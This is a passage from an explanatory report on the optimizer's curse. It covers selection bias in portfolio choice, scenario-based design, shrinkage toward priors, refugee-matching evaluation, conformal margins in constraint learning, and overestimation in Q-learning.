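In *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, Rice (2026) tested the formula on daily returns of 49 American industry portfolios from 1990 to 2026. Every 21 trading days, Rice chose the mix of portfolios with the lowest estimated variance, then measured how much its returns varied over the next 21 trading days.

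| Days of data | q | Realized ÷ estimated variance, in theory | Realized ÷ estimated variance, observed | Realized volatility per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.82 | 29.75 | 44.07 | 23.5% |
| 120 | 0.41 | 2.86 | 3.77 | 13.0% |
| 250 | 0.20 | 1.55 | 2.06 | 11.8% |
| 500 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.63 | 11.6% |

With 60 days of data, the mix that looked safest was riskier than putting equal amounts into all 49 industries, which requires no data and would have given a volatility of 17.9%. Part of the gap comes from selection, and part from the heavy tails of real returns and changes in markets over time. With 500 days, even portfolios built with methods that reduce the estimation noise had about 1.5 times their estimated variance, so most of the 1.63 probably has causes other than selection.

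A similar result applies to designs that must meet safety requirements. In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, considered an engineer who draws N random scenarios and finds the cheapest design that works in all of them. Suppose the design has d free variables and the problem is convex, which means roughly that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The probability that the design fails in a new scenario is its violation probability, v. Campi and Garatti proved that

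P(v > ε) ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. For problems in which exactly d scenarios always determine the solution, the two sides are equal. We can get the average of v by integrating the right side over ε from 0 to 1. Each of the d terms contributes 1/(N + 1), so the average is d/(N + 1).

Suppose a plan for a power grid has d = 50 adjustable settings, optimized so that it avoids overloads on N = 1,000 randomly drawn days. Its observed failure rate on those days is zero, but its expected failure rate on a new day can be as high as 50/1,001, or about 5%.

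*On the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs* (2009) derives the average by counting. One way to count is to draw 1,001 days and find the best plan for all of them. At most 50 of these days would change the plan if removed individually. Suppose we then set aside one day at random and optimize for the other 1,000. The new plan fails on the missing day only if removing that day changed the plan, which has a probability of at most 50/1,001.

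If the engineer had fixed the plan before drawing the days, 1,000 days without an overload would be strong evidence of safety, because a plan that fails on 5% of days would have a chance of about 5 in 10²³ of passing them all. But a plan optimized on those days can pass all of them and still fail on 5% of new days.

More scenarios reduce the problem. For a design with ten variables, Campi and Garatti calculate that 2,942 scenarios are enough to keep the violation probability below 1%, except with a probability of 1 in 100,000. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), which uses the theorem to control machines, notes that it holds for any probability distribution of the uncertainty. The scenarios must be independent draws from the distribution the design will later face. The theorem does not cover typical neural network policies, because training them is not a convex problem.

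## Can shrinking the estimates toward a prior remove the bias?

Shrinkage removes the bias if the prior is right. A prior is a probability distribution for an option's true risk before anyone has measured it, and shrinkage moves each noisy estimate toward the prior's average. Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy in *The optimizer's curse* and called it "disciplined skepticism". The difficulty is finding a prior close enough to the truth.

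### The formula

Suppose the true costs of a company's options vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, and the estimate for one option has an error with standard deviation σ. Both are normally distributed. Once the company has the estimate ĉ, the probability density of each possible true cost c is proportional to

exp(−(c − μ)² / 2τ²) · exp(−(ĉ − c)² / 2σ²)

The first factor is small when c is far from the prior mean, and the second is small when c is far from the estimate. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

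(c − μ) / τ² = (ĉ − c) / σ²

and solving for c gives the posterior mean, which is the average true cost of options with this estimate:

posterior mean = μ + w · (ĉ − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w equals Arbuzov's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. If the measurement is exact, w is 1 and the estimate does not change. As the noise grows, w falls toward zero and the posterior mean approaches μ.

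When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option looks best. Suppose the prior harm rate is 5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the company has measured two chatbots:

| Option | Estimated harm | Standard deviation of the error | Weight w | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3 points | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 | 4.1% |
| B | 3% | 1 point | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3.4% |

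A has the lower raw risk estimate, but B has the lower posterior mean, so the company should choose B. Given both measurements, the probability that B is actually safer is about 64%.

### Why the disappointment disappears

In a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler recommend ranking the options by their posterior means instead of by the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof that this removes the bias. For any given set of estimates, each option's posterior mean is, by definition, its average true cost. The company's choice depends only on the estimates, so this also holds for the option it chooses. The forecast is therefore right on average for every set of estimates, and so also overall.

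The same argument shows that shrinking the estimates also improves the choices, which, according to the post, Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address. Given the estimates, the option with the lowest posterior mean has the lowest average true harm, so no rule that uses the same information can do better on average than choosing that option. In the example, choosing B instead of A reduces expected harm by about 0.7 points.

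The same formula works for a search of any size, because w does not depend on the number of options.

The corrected figures are still biased in the earlier sense. If a chatbot's true harm rate is 2% and the company measures it as imprecisely as A's, the posterior means will average 4.1% over many repeated measurements. Shrinkage makes exceptionally safe options look more dangerous than they are, and exceptionally dangerous ones look safer. These errors cancel out across all the options with the same estimate, which is what matters to a company that knows only the estimates.

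Shrinkage removes the bias only under certain conditions. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) contrast two situations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a study from the technology company Meta. A company that tests many different changes and launches the ones that pass needs no correction for selection beyond shrinkage. Further correction is needed if the company tests a single change repeatedly and estimates its effect from only the tests that passed. For example, a chatbot one standard deviation over the limit passes about one test in six. If a company retests it until it passes and then discards the failed tests, the risk estimate will be too low even with the right prior.

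### When the ranking stays the same

If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options share a prior, shrinkage moves every estimate toward the same point by the same proportion. The ranking doesn't change, so shrinkage corrects the forecast without reducing regret.

Shrinking can still change the decision when there is a limit. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 candidates have a true cost one standard deviation of the noise above the limit, and 10 have one equally far below it. Approving every candidate with an estimate under the limit lets through about 14 bad ones and 8 good ones. Because this prior has only two possible values, the company has to work out the average true cost for each estimate with Bayes' rule instead of the formula for a normal prior. That average is under the limit only if the estimate is at least 1.1 standard deviations under it. Under this rule, the company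 approves between one and two bad candidates and between four and five good ones. The share of approved candidates over the limit falls from nearly two thirds to about a quarter, but the company rejects more than half of the good candidates. A company that wants a smaller share of bad candidates can use a cautious bound, which adds a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

### Estimating the prior from the options

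Companies seldom know μ and τ in advance, but they can estimate both from a set of options. The average of the estimates is an estimate of μ. The variance of the estimates is roughly τ² + σ², so subtracting the known noise variance σ² leaves an estimate of τ². Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes, and Berman and colleagues use a version of it.

Suppose ten chatbots have estimated harm rates that average 10% with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The estimated variance of the true rates is 1.25² − 1² ≈ 0.56, which gives each chatbot's own estimate a weight of 0.36. If the best-looking chatbot is estimated at 8%, its shrunken estimate is about 9.3%.

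A hierarchical model also treats μ, and sometimes τ, as uncertain and gives them priors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes Smith and Winkler's version, which shrinks each estimate toward a weighted average of a general prior mean and the mean of the options' estimates. Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* reports that Gelman, Rogard and Lu also used a hierarchical model for plans made up of many choices. They compared it with the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model to estimate the bias.

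With few options, the estimate of τ² is very noisy. Suppose half of the variation in the scores is real, so the correct weight is 0.5. About 52% of the time, the scores of two options differ by less than noise alone would lead us to expect. The method then sets τ² to zero and gives both options the same estimate, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. With ten options, this still happens about 12% of the time. Berman and colleagues also warn that when one option is far better than the rest, shrinking toward the group average can make it look worse than it is.

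Having more options doesn't correct errors that all the estimates share. If a cost model underestimates every chatbot's harm by 2 points, the group average is also 2 points too low, so the estimates shrink toward the wrong number.

### Tests in online experiments

Technology companies run thousands of randomized controlled experiments to test changes on users, then launch the changes that seem to help. They often use the same data to report how much each launched change helped, so the reported gains tend to be too high. Companies can repeat the experiments to check whether shrinkage reduces this bias.

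Mudd and colleagues at Meta estimate the prior variance from past experiments and usually set the prior mean to zero, since most changes have small effects. Ordinary shrinkage then uses the same prior variance τ² for every experiment. Their hybrid method replaces it with a variance that depends on the experiment's own estimate x:

prior variance for this experiment = (x² + τ²) / 4

If τ and σ are both 1, ordinary shrinkage turns an estimate of 1 into 0.5 and an estimate of 10 into 5. The hybrid method turns the same estimates into 0.33 and 9.6. It shrinks small effects more than ordinary shrinkage does and very large ones hardly at all, so a change with an exceptional effect keeps most of its measured gain.

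In simulations with 10,000 experiments and a correct prior, ordinary shrinkage left no bias among the selected experiments, as the theory predicts. It did worse as the true average effect moved away from the assumed value of zero. When a few true effects were extremely large, ordinary shrinkage could be less accurate than no correction. The hybrid method was more accurate than no correction in all of these tests, although ordinary shrinkage was better when the prior was correct.

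Mudd and colleagues also simulated a company that selects changes on two measures and then estimates the effect on only one. The more strongly the true effects on the two measures were correlated, the more ordinary shrinkage overcorrected. A company that chooses chatbots by their estimated helpfulness and harm, then corrects only the harm estimates, is in a similar position. If the more helpful chatbots also tend to be more harmful, a prior for harm that ignores helpfulness will be too low for the chatbots the company picks.

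The test on real data used 167 experiments. Each had about 940 experimental units, which could be groups of users. Meta had repeated every experiment with the same change and a new sample. The table gives the average absolute difference between each estimate and the repeat's result, along with the coverage of the 90% intervals from an earlier paper of the same title by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025).

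| Method | Average difference from the repeat | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.00128 | 92% |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 0.00112 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.00101 | 91% |

Hybrid shrinkage reduced the average difference between the estimates and the repeats by 21%. The repeats are noisy too, so even perfect estimates would have differed from them. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of the gain came from correcting overestimated winners. The uncorrected intervals already had about the right coverage, which suggests that selection had not distorted this sample badly.

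The hybrid method would be risky for a learned cost or reward model with heavy-tailed errors. It shrinks extreme estimates only slightly because it assumes that errors are normal and that large true effects are possible. In the earlier example of a score of 10 with heavy-tailed errors, the true value averaged about 0.4. With the same error variance, ordinary shrinkage would give an estimate of 2.5, and the hybrid method would give 8.9.

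Berman and colleagues compared shrinkage with other corrections and found that the best one depends on what the decision maker wants. They simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, and repeated each setting 20,000 times. The true difference between the treatments ranged from zero to one standard deviation of the individual outcomes.

They recommend cross-fitting for an unbiased forecast of the chosen treatment when the difference is zero or modest. Cross-fitting means picking a winner on one half of the data, measuring it on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. When the difference is at least 0.8 standard deviations, they recommend no correction for any of the goals. The uncorrected averages are still the better guide for picking a treatment, because using only half the data to choose makes mistakes more likely. With 100 participants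 and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, their formula gives a 16% chance of picking the worse treatment with all the data and a 24% chance with half.

Shrinkage did best when the goal was a small mean squared error, which counts random error as well as bias. Berman and colleagues also ran simulations with two to ten treatments, based on data from the testing platform Optimizely. For this setting, they recommend shrinkage for a small mean squared error, cross-fitting for an unbiased forecast of the chosen treatment, and the uncorrected averages for choosing the treatment. But as the number of treatments grew, bootstrap corrections came to have a lower mean squared error than shrinkage.

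The Optimizely figures also show why the shape of the prior matters. In the simulation, 82% of treatments have no effect, and the other effects have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. A normal prior with the same overall variance has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With this prior, if the noise is 0.9 points and the baseline is known, an estimated gain of 1 point shrinks only to about 0.9. The correct posterior mean is about 0.04 points, because an estimate that small almost always comes from a treatment that does nothing.

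### The dispute over priors

The main objection to shrinkage is that nobody knows the right prior, so the correction replaces the estimates' error with one from the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the proof works only if the company's prior matches the distribution the true values come from. People who know little tend to choose a prior that is too wide, which leaves part of the bias in place.

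Suppose the company picks the chatbot with the lowest estimated harm rate out of 30. The true rates are normally distributed with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The noise in the estimates is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. On average, the chosen chatbot's estimate is 7.1%, while its true rate is 8.6%. The table shows how different priors would change the forecast.

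| Prior | Mean and standard deviation | Average forecast | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 7.1% | 1.4 points |
| Correct | 10%, 1 point | 8.6% | 0 |
| Too wide | 10%, 2 points | 7.7% | 0.9 points |
| Too narrow | 10%, 0.5 points | 9.4% | −0.9 points |
| Too optimistic | 8%, 1 point | 7.6% | 1.0 point |
| Far too optimistic | 7%, 1 point | 7.1% | 1.5 points |

A prior that is too wide still removes some of the bias. An optimistic one can be worse than no correction at all.

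When the noise is unequal, an optimistic prior can also change the choice. If the company in the A and B example used a prior mean of 3% instead of 5%, the posterior means would be 2.7% for A and 3.0% for B, and it would choose A, the badly measured option. An optimistic prior favors options with little data because their estimates move further toward a low number.

One reply is that using a raw estimate amounts to assuming an extremely wide prior, which is often less plausible than a rough guess. Gelman (2013) gives the example of an estimated difference of 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3, in the probability that a baby is a girl. Earlier evidence made a true difference of even 1 point implausible. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the posterior mean is 0.08 points, a hundredth of the raw estimate.

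A company can also check whether its decision depends on the exact prior. In the A and B example, with a prior mean of 5%, B remains the better choice if the prior standard deviation is below about 3.9 points, nearly twice the assumed value. With a standard deviation of 2 points, B remains better if the prior mean is above about 3.6%. The company needs only enough evidence to rule out priors beyond those limits.

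Data can settle much of the dispute when there are many past cases. Mudd and colleagues recommend predictive checks, which simulate the results expected if the model is right and compare them with the actual results. Repeated experiments provide a more direct check.

None of this helps much with rare disasters. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 random questions and expresses its prior as a set of imaginary answers, some harmful and some harmless. This is a beta prior, and the posterior mean is the share of harmful answers among all the answers, real and imaginary.

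| Imaginary answers (harmful, harmless) | Posterior mean after 100 harmful answers | Posterior mean after none |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 10.1% | 0.10% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| 0.01, 1 | 10.0% | 0.001% |

The three priors give almost the same answer for a common harm, but their answers differ by a factor of 100 for a harm that never occurred in the test, and the data can't show which is right. Estimating the prior from other chatbots doesn't solve this if none of them has caused that harm either. If two chatbots pass all 1,000 questions, any difference between their estimated risks comes entirely from the priors.

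## Does a model that tests well give correct risk figures for the policy chosen with it?

A model that tests well can still give incorrect risk figures for the policy chosen with it, because a test score is an average over ordinary cases and optimization can lead the policy to cases that are rare in the test. Suppose a risk model is exact on 99% of a chatbot's answers but underestimates the probability of harm by 50 percentage points on the other 1%. Its average error in a random test is half a point. If optimizing the chatbot against this model makes half of its answers the rare kind, the estimated harm rate will be 25 points too low.

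Both errors are weighted sums. Let e(x) be the model's error on case x, p(x) the frequency of x in the test data and q(x) its frequency under the chosen policy:

average error in the test = Σ p(x) · e(x)

error in the forecast for the policy = Σ q(x) · e(x)

A good test score puts almost no limit on e(x) where p(x) is close to zero, and those cases may dominate the second sum.

A company can choose a policy with one model and evaluate it with another trained on separate data, as in cross-fitting. This corrects for random noise but not for errors that both models share.

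### A common practice

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines how often researchers use a fitted model to evaluate a policy. The authors searched the journal Management Science for papers from 2015 to 2024 that fit a model to data, use it to improve a decision, and present the improvement as a main result. Of the 55 papers they found, 53 used a fitted model to estimate the size of the improvement, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decision.

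Many of the 53 papers gave no reason for trusting the risk figure. Twenty-five papers cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability when retrained on different samples, and seven its calibration. Only nine reported confidence intervals, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimization.

### Two models that pass the checks

Bastani and colleagues construct two examples in which the usual checks fail. In the first, the model has the wrong shape. Suppose a drug's benefit rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. A researcher gives patients random doses and fits a straight line through the origin. With unlimited data, the line explains 96% of the variation in benefit. It predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, so the optimizer chooses that dose, where the true benefit is zero.

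Splitting the data doesn't reveal the mistake, because both halves produce the same line, and random assignment doesn't prevent it. Such a sudden drop is unusual in practice, but Bastani and colleagues needed it only because their example has a single variable. With many variables, a model can be badly wrong in far more places without losing much accuracy.

A more flexible model would fit the drop, but flexible models need regularization, a penalty that keeps them from fitting noise. The second example shows that this penalty can cause the same problem even when the model has the right form. Suppose an agency places refugees in city A or city B. Each person has a qualification score x, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each unit of x raises the person's outcome by 10 points in either city. Moving people between the cities therefore does not change the average outcome. The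 model has one coefficient for the effect of x in both cities and another for its extra effect in B. The correct values are 10 and 0.

If nearly everyone in the data went to B, the data show that the two coefficients add up to 10 but give little information about each one separately. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, so it estimates them as 5 and 5 rather than 10 and 0, because 25 + 25 is less than 100. The model then predicts 10x in B, which is right, and 5x in A, which is wrong. The policy chosen with it sends everyone with a negative x to A, because the model predicts that their low score will matter less there. The predicted average gain is 2 points, but the true gain is zero.

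This model tests well because hardly anyone in the test data lives in A. It is also stable. The penalty splits the coefficients the same way each time, so a second model trained on separate data also predicts the false gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that the test error can shrink to zero as the data grow while the false gain stays above a fixed level. In their proof, the share of people in A also shrinks as the data grow. If that share stayed fixed and the penalty faded as the data grew, the false gain would eventually disappear.

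### The dispute over refugee matching

Resettlement agencies in several countries have used algorithms to decide where refugees should live. The algorithm predicts each person's chance of finding work in each location, then looks for the assignment with the most predicted jobs. According to Bastani and colleagues, published studies report employment gains of 22% to 75%, all estimated with some form of model-based evaluation.

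To test that method, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees for whom no assignment could be better than any other. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of one number for the person and one for the location, so if two people swapped locations, one would gain exactly as much as the other lost. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 new ones to 43 locations. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the original 2018 study, the predicted gain was around 60%.

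Two other types of model also predicted smaller gains. Another refugee-matching study had used retraining on resampled data as a check. Here, the same check still left a large false gain for the boosted trees, and it did not reduce the false gain for a penalized regression.

The simulation shows that the method can produce an impressive figure whether or not there is a gain, so the figure alone is weak evidence of one. It doesn't show that the real algorithms fail. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers before publishing it, and the team from the 2018 study responded with new estimates. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used inverse probability weighting, which relies on the real outcomes of people who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. They also used two "augmented"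 versions, which start from a model's predictions and correct them with those outcomes. The table shows the results for the original data and assignments, where 33.7% of the refugees had actually found work.

| Method | Estimated gain in employment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 13.2 points | none |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 points | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 points | −4.5 to 23.6 |
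| Augmented weighting, local version | 10.8 points | 1.1 to 20.6 |

The new estimates are close to the old one, and Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original result. Across all their variations, the 30 estimates that use real outcomes range from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and six of the intervals extend below zero. These estimates are fairly good evidence that the algorithm helps, although they share much of their data and so aren't independent. They are weaker evidence about the size of the gain, because most of the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate overestimate.

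Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization protected their estimates. If their models shrank the differences between locations toward zero, the models could still have found a good assignment while underestimating its benefit. For some of their newer models, which are Bayesian, they rely on the argument for posterior means, which holds if the prior is reasonable. But the boosted trees in the simulation were also regularized, and they overestimated the gain badly. Regularization can lead a model to overestimate or underestimate the gain, depending on the data.

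Bastani and colleagues call this situation "medium data". About 30,000 past placements are enough to train a model that tests well, but they include few cases that can be used to check the algorithm's recommendations directly. If 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of every 1,000 refugees would have gone by chance to the one the algorithm recommends.

The Immigration Policy Lab (2019), which developed the algorithm, estimated from past data that it would have raised employment among asylum seekers in Switzerland from 15% to 26%. According to Stanford University, Switzerland has been testing the algorithm more directly since 2020, in a randomized trial where about half of the participants receive a recommended location and the rest go through the usual process.

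### Learned constraints in engineering design

Engineering offers cleaner measurements of this problem than refugee placement does. Nobody can place the same refugee twice, but an engineer can use a simulator to check how a chosen design performs.

Suppose an engineer wants the cheapest water network that keeps the pressure at every junction above a minimum. The simulator is too slow for a search over millions of designs, so the engineer trains a model on a sample of simulated ones and searches with the model instead. Let h(x) be the amount by which design x misses the requirement, so that x is safe if h(x) ≤ 0. In the earlier notation, h is the true cost minus the limit. The search then solves

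minimize price(x), subject to ĥ(x) ≤ 0

where ĥ is the model's estimate of h. Researchers call this optimization with constraint learning.

A solution chosen with a model that tests well can be far from safe. In *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026) fitted polynomials to 100 noisy measurements of a constraint function, h. They chose the polynomial's degree by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data left out of its training. At the solution that looked best, the true value of h was about 32,293, and any value above zero violates the constraint. The quantity they were minimizing appeared to be −11,614, but its true minimum is zero.

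### Staying near the training data

One remedy is a trust region, also called a validity domain, which keeps the search close to the training data. The simplest is a box that limits each variable to the range it had in training. A convex hull is tighter because it contains only weighted averages of the training designs.

Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, add the outcome to the hull, so that a design and its predicted outcome must together be a weighted average of training designs and their measured outcomes. This excludes some designs inside the ordinary hull whose predictions look too good compared with the data. In 37,800 experiments on seven mathematical test functions, with two ways of sampling the training data, the extended hull had the smallest typical prediction error at the chosen design in 13 of the 14 combinations of function and sampling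 method.

The restriction can also exclude good designs. In a simulated pricing problem, the typical violation of a demand limit was 11% as large with the extended hull as with the box, but the revenue estimate was almost 11 times as far from the true optimum.

Zhu and Burer also applied trust regions to a model of American avocado sales. Without a trust region, the optimization set the price at $2.00, the highest allowed, in seven of eight sales regions, though past prices averaged $1.14. The predicted weekly profit was $45.8 million, and it fell to $39.5 million with the box, $38.0 million with the ordinary hull and $32.5 million with the extended hull. Nobody knows the true profit at these prices, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from correcting false optimism and how much is real profit lost.

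Öztekin and colleagues instead fit a new local model at each step of the search and stay within the hull of the data used to fit it. This avoided the very large violation in their example. But of the 16 steps where the local model's test error was below their threshold, 10 violated the true constraint, all but one by less than 1. The best acceptable design usually lies on the edge of the constraint, where a small error in the model is enough to make the chosen design unsafe.

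### The conformal margin

Another remedy is conformal prediction, which adds a safety margin based on the model's errors on data not used to train it. Suppose the engineer simulates 99 random designs, calculates the underestimate h − ĥ for each, and sorts the results. The 90th smallest becomes the margin q̂, and the chosen design x must satisfy ĥ(x) + q̂ ≤ 0. If we draw one more random design, its underestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So however bad the model is, there is a 90% chance that this underestimate is no larger than q̂, in which case the margin "covers" the design.

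Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, built such margins into the search and widened them where a second model expects larger errors. Their guarantee for the chosen design needs an extra assumption, roughly that the margin is no less likely to cover the model's error in designs that pass the search's constraint. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail if the search favours regions where the margin is too small. There is some reason to expect that failure, since an unsafe design can pass only if the model underestimates its danger by more than the margin. In their own tests on a chemical reactor, at least 90% of the chosen designs were safe with each of four types of model.

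Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove that coverage of random designs does not by itself limit the risk of the chosen ones. Their counterexample fits in a square. Suppose a product contains amounts u and v of two chemicals, each between 0 and 1, and is safe if the total is at most 1:

h = u + v − 1

The model has learned only about the second chemical:

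ĥ = v − 1

The underestimate is h − ĥ = u. For random products, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a margin that covers 90% of them is about 0.9. With that margin, the search accepts any product with v ≤ 0.1.

Now suppose every customer wants as much v as possible, but some want as much u as possible and others want as little as possible. Those who want little u get u = 0 and v = 0.1, which is safe. Those who want more get u = 1 and v = 0.1, an unsafe total of 1.1. If all customers want as much u as possible, every chosen product is unsafe, although the margin covers exactly the guaranteed 90% of random products. A 99% margin would lower the total to 1.01, but every one of these products would still be over the limit. The same thing happens if the model is ĥ = v − ½, which is right on average.

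### How much coverage is lost in practice

Thind and colleagues tested the margin on Ovalle and colleagues' reactor, a simulated chemical plant known as Williams–Otto, and a model of Hanoi's water network. They ran the search with many objectives, such as different sets of prices, and simulated each chosen design.

| Benchmark | Unsafe designs without a margin | Unsafe designs with a 90% margin |
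|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

On random designs, the same margins had coverage of 89% to 94%. In six of the 15 runs, slightly more designs were unsafe with the margin than without it. The conformal step added little, partly because Thind and colleagues had already trained these models to overestimate h at most points. In two runs, the margin was slightly negative. The high failure rates are more striking because the models were cautious on ordinary designs.

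A separate experiment measured coverage directly, using random objectives drawn the same way as those of Ovalle and colleagues. Its 30 runs combined different models and margins on the reactor and the Williams–Otto plant. Coverage of random designs was between 89.5% and 99%, but coverage of the chosen designs was below 90% in 26 runs and as low as 17%. One combination, a formula as the model with a margin scaled to its expected error, did fairly well, with coverage of at least 94% in four out of five runs.

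Thind and colleagues then added a penalty that pulled the search toward a design well inside the safe region. As they strengthened the penalty, coverage of the chosen designs rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. The models and margins stayed the same throughout, so optimization pressure must have caused the loss of coverage.

A stricter margin helped only partly. With a 99% margin on the reactor, the designs chosen with the formula all had coverage, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse than with a 90% margin. With a neural network, coverage was still only 76% to 96%.

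### Why reweighting fails

When new cases differ from the calibration cases in a known way, statisticians often reweight the calibration data. If a kind of case is three times as common among the new cases as among the calibration cases, it gets three times the weight. Researchers have used this method to restore conformal guarantees in biomolecular design, where a model's predictions influence which molecules a laboratory tests next.

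Reweighting fails when the learned constraint is active, meaning the chosen design lies exactly on its boundary. With two variables, this boundary is usually a curve with no area, so a random calibration design has zero probability of landing on it. In the example with two chemicals, every chosen product is at one of two points on the line v = 0.1. No finite weights can turn a sample spread over the whole square into one concentrated on those two points.

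Thind and colleagues prove that the necessary weights don't exist if the model's errors have a continuous distribution and the constraint is active for any positive share of the objectives. In their certification experiments, the constraint was active for 64% of the chosen designs on the reactor and 70% on the plant.

Random designs near the boundary are also a poor substitute for the chosen designs. Thind and colleagues collected random designs that were about as close to the boundary as the chosen ones. In almost every run, the margin covered the random designs more often than it covered the chosen ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. The optimizer moves along the boundary as well as toward it, and it can end up where the model underestimates h the most.

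### Calibrating on the optimizer's own choices

Thind and colleagues' remedy, selected-risk calibration, tests a margin on designs that the optimizer chose using that margin. The engineer draws random objectives of the kind expected in use, runs the search for each, and simulates the resulting designs. The share that are unsafe estimates the risk that a chosen design is unsafe, so the method does not require calibration designs to resemble chosen ones.

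The procedure compares five margins of different shapes, from a constant one to one proportional to the model's expected error. It adjusts their sizes so that each worsens the objective by the same amount on average. It then runs all five on 300 objectives and selects the one with the fewest unsafe designs. It tests that margin, unchanged, on 300 new objectives to avoid the optimizer's curse.

In the experiments, the target risk was at most 12%. A margin passed if at most 19 of the 300 final designs (about 6%) were unsafe. This stricter threshold comes from an exact binomial bound. If the true risk were above 12%, the chance of seeing 19 or fewer unsafe designs would be less than one in 800. With 40 margins to test, the chance of wrongly approving any of them is therefore at most 5%.

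Of the 40 margins, 28 passed. Thind and colleagues checked 22 of these on another 200 objectives each, and the highest failure rate was 5%. Eight of the rejected margins had failure rates between 13% and 20% in the same check. A second round of certification gave the same result for 39 of the 40.

They also tested a more complex correction that learns directly from the model's errors on chosen designs. They adjusted the competing methods so that each gave up about the same amount of the objective. The table shows the share of unsafe designs at the largest of three budgets.

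| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction learned from chosen designs | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Ovalle and colleagues' margin | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| The same margin, retrained with the extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Constant extra margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Ensemble of five models | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Box around the training data | 28% | 26% | 20% |

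Across all budgets, the new correction produced no more unsafe designs than its competitor in 57 of 62 comparisons. Retraining the older margin with the same extra data helped much less on two of the three benchmarks, so the new correction's advantage doesn't come from the data alone. The ensemble did better on the water network, where the original model was already very accurate. With the smallest budget, even the new correction left 42% of the reactor designs unsafe. The convex hull sacrificed too much to be included in the comparison on the reactor and the plant, and in one run 63 of its 200 designs were still unsafe.

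These failure rates are probably higher than random objectives would produce, because two of the five families of objectives were meant to steer the search toward designs whose risk the model underestimated. This may partly explain why Ovalle and colleagues' margin did so much worse here than in their own tests.

Certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator calls: 1,500 to compare the five shapes and 300 for the final test. Ovalle and colleagues used only 1,000 simulated designs to build and calibrate their reactor model. The extra calls could have been used to train a better model. They must also be made before the model is used, so the method works only where someone can check whether a sample of chosen designs is safe. The method can also fail to find a margin, as it did in two of the 16 runs, where none passed at any level of sacrifice.

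A certificate applies only to the optimizer and the mix of objectives in the test. A better optimizer could find unsafe designs that the old one missed, so a new optimizer needs a new certificate. The 12% is an average over the mix, so with five equally common families of objectives, one could have a risk of 60% if the other four had none. If a company later used the margin only for that family, 60% of its designs would be unsafe, even though the certificate was correct.

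## How did Q-learning research find and reduce the same bias?

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz showed in 1993 that Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, tends to overestimate how good actions are. At every training step, the method picks the highest of several noisy estimates and learns from it. An engineer who searches with a fixed model makes the selection error once per search, but in Q-learning the error can pass from one estimate to the next and grow. Most remedies use a second estimate to check the first.

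### Where the maximum comes in

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The learning program, or agent, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. Each time it takes an action, it receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′, and updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

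The estimate moves toward the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and the step size α controls how far it moves. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

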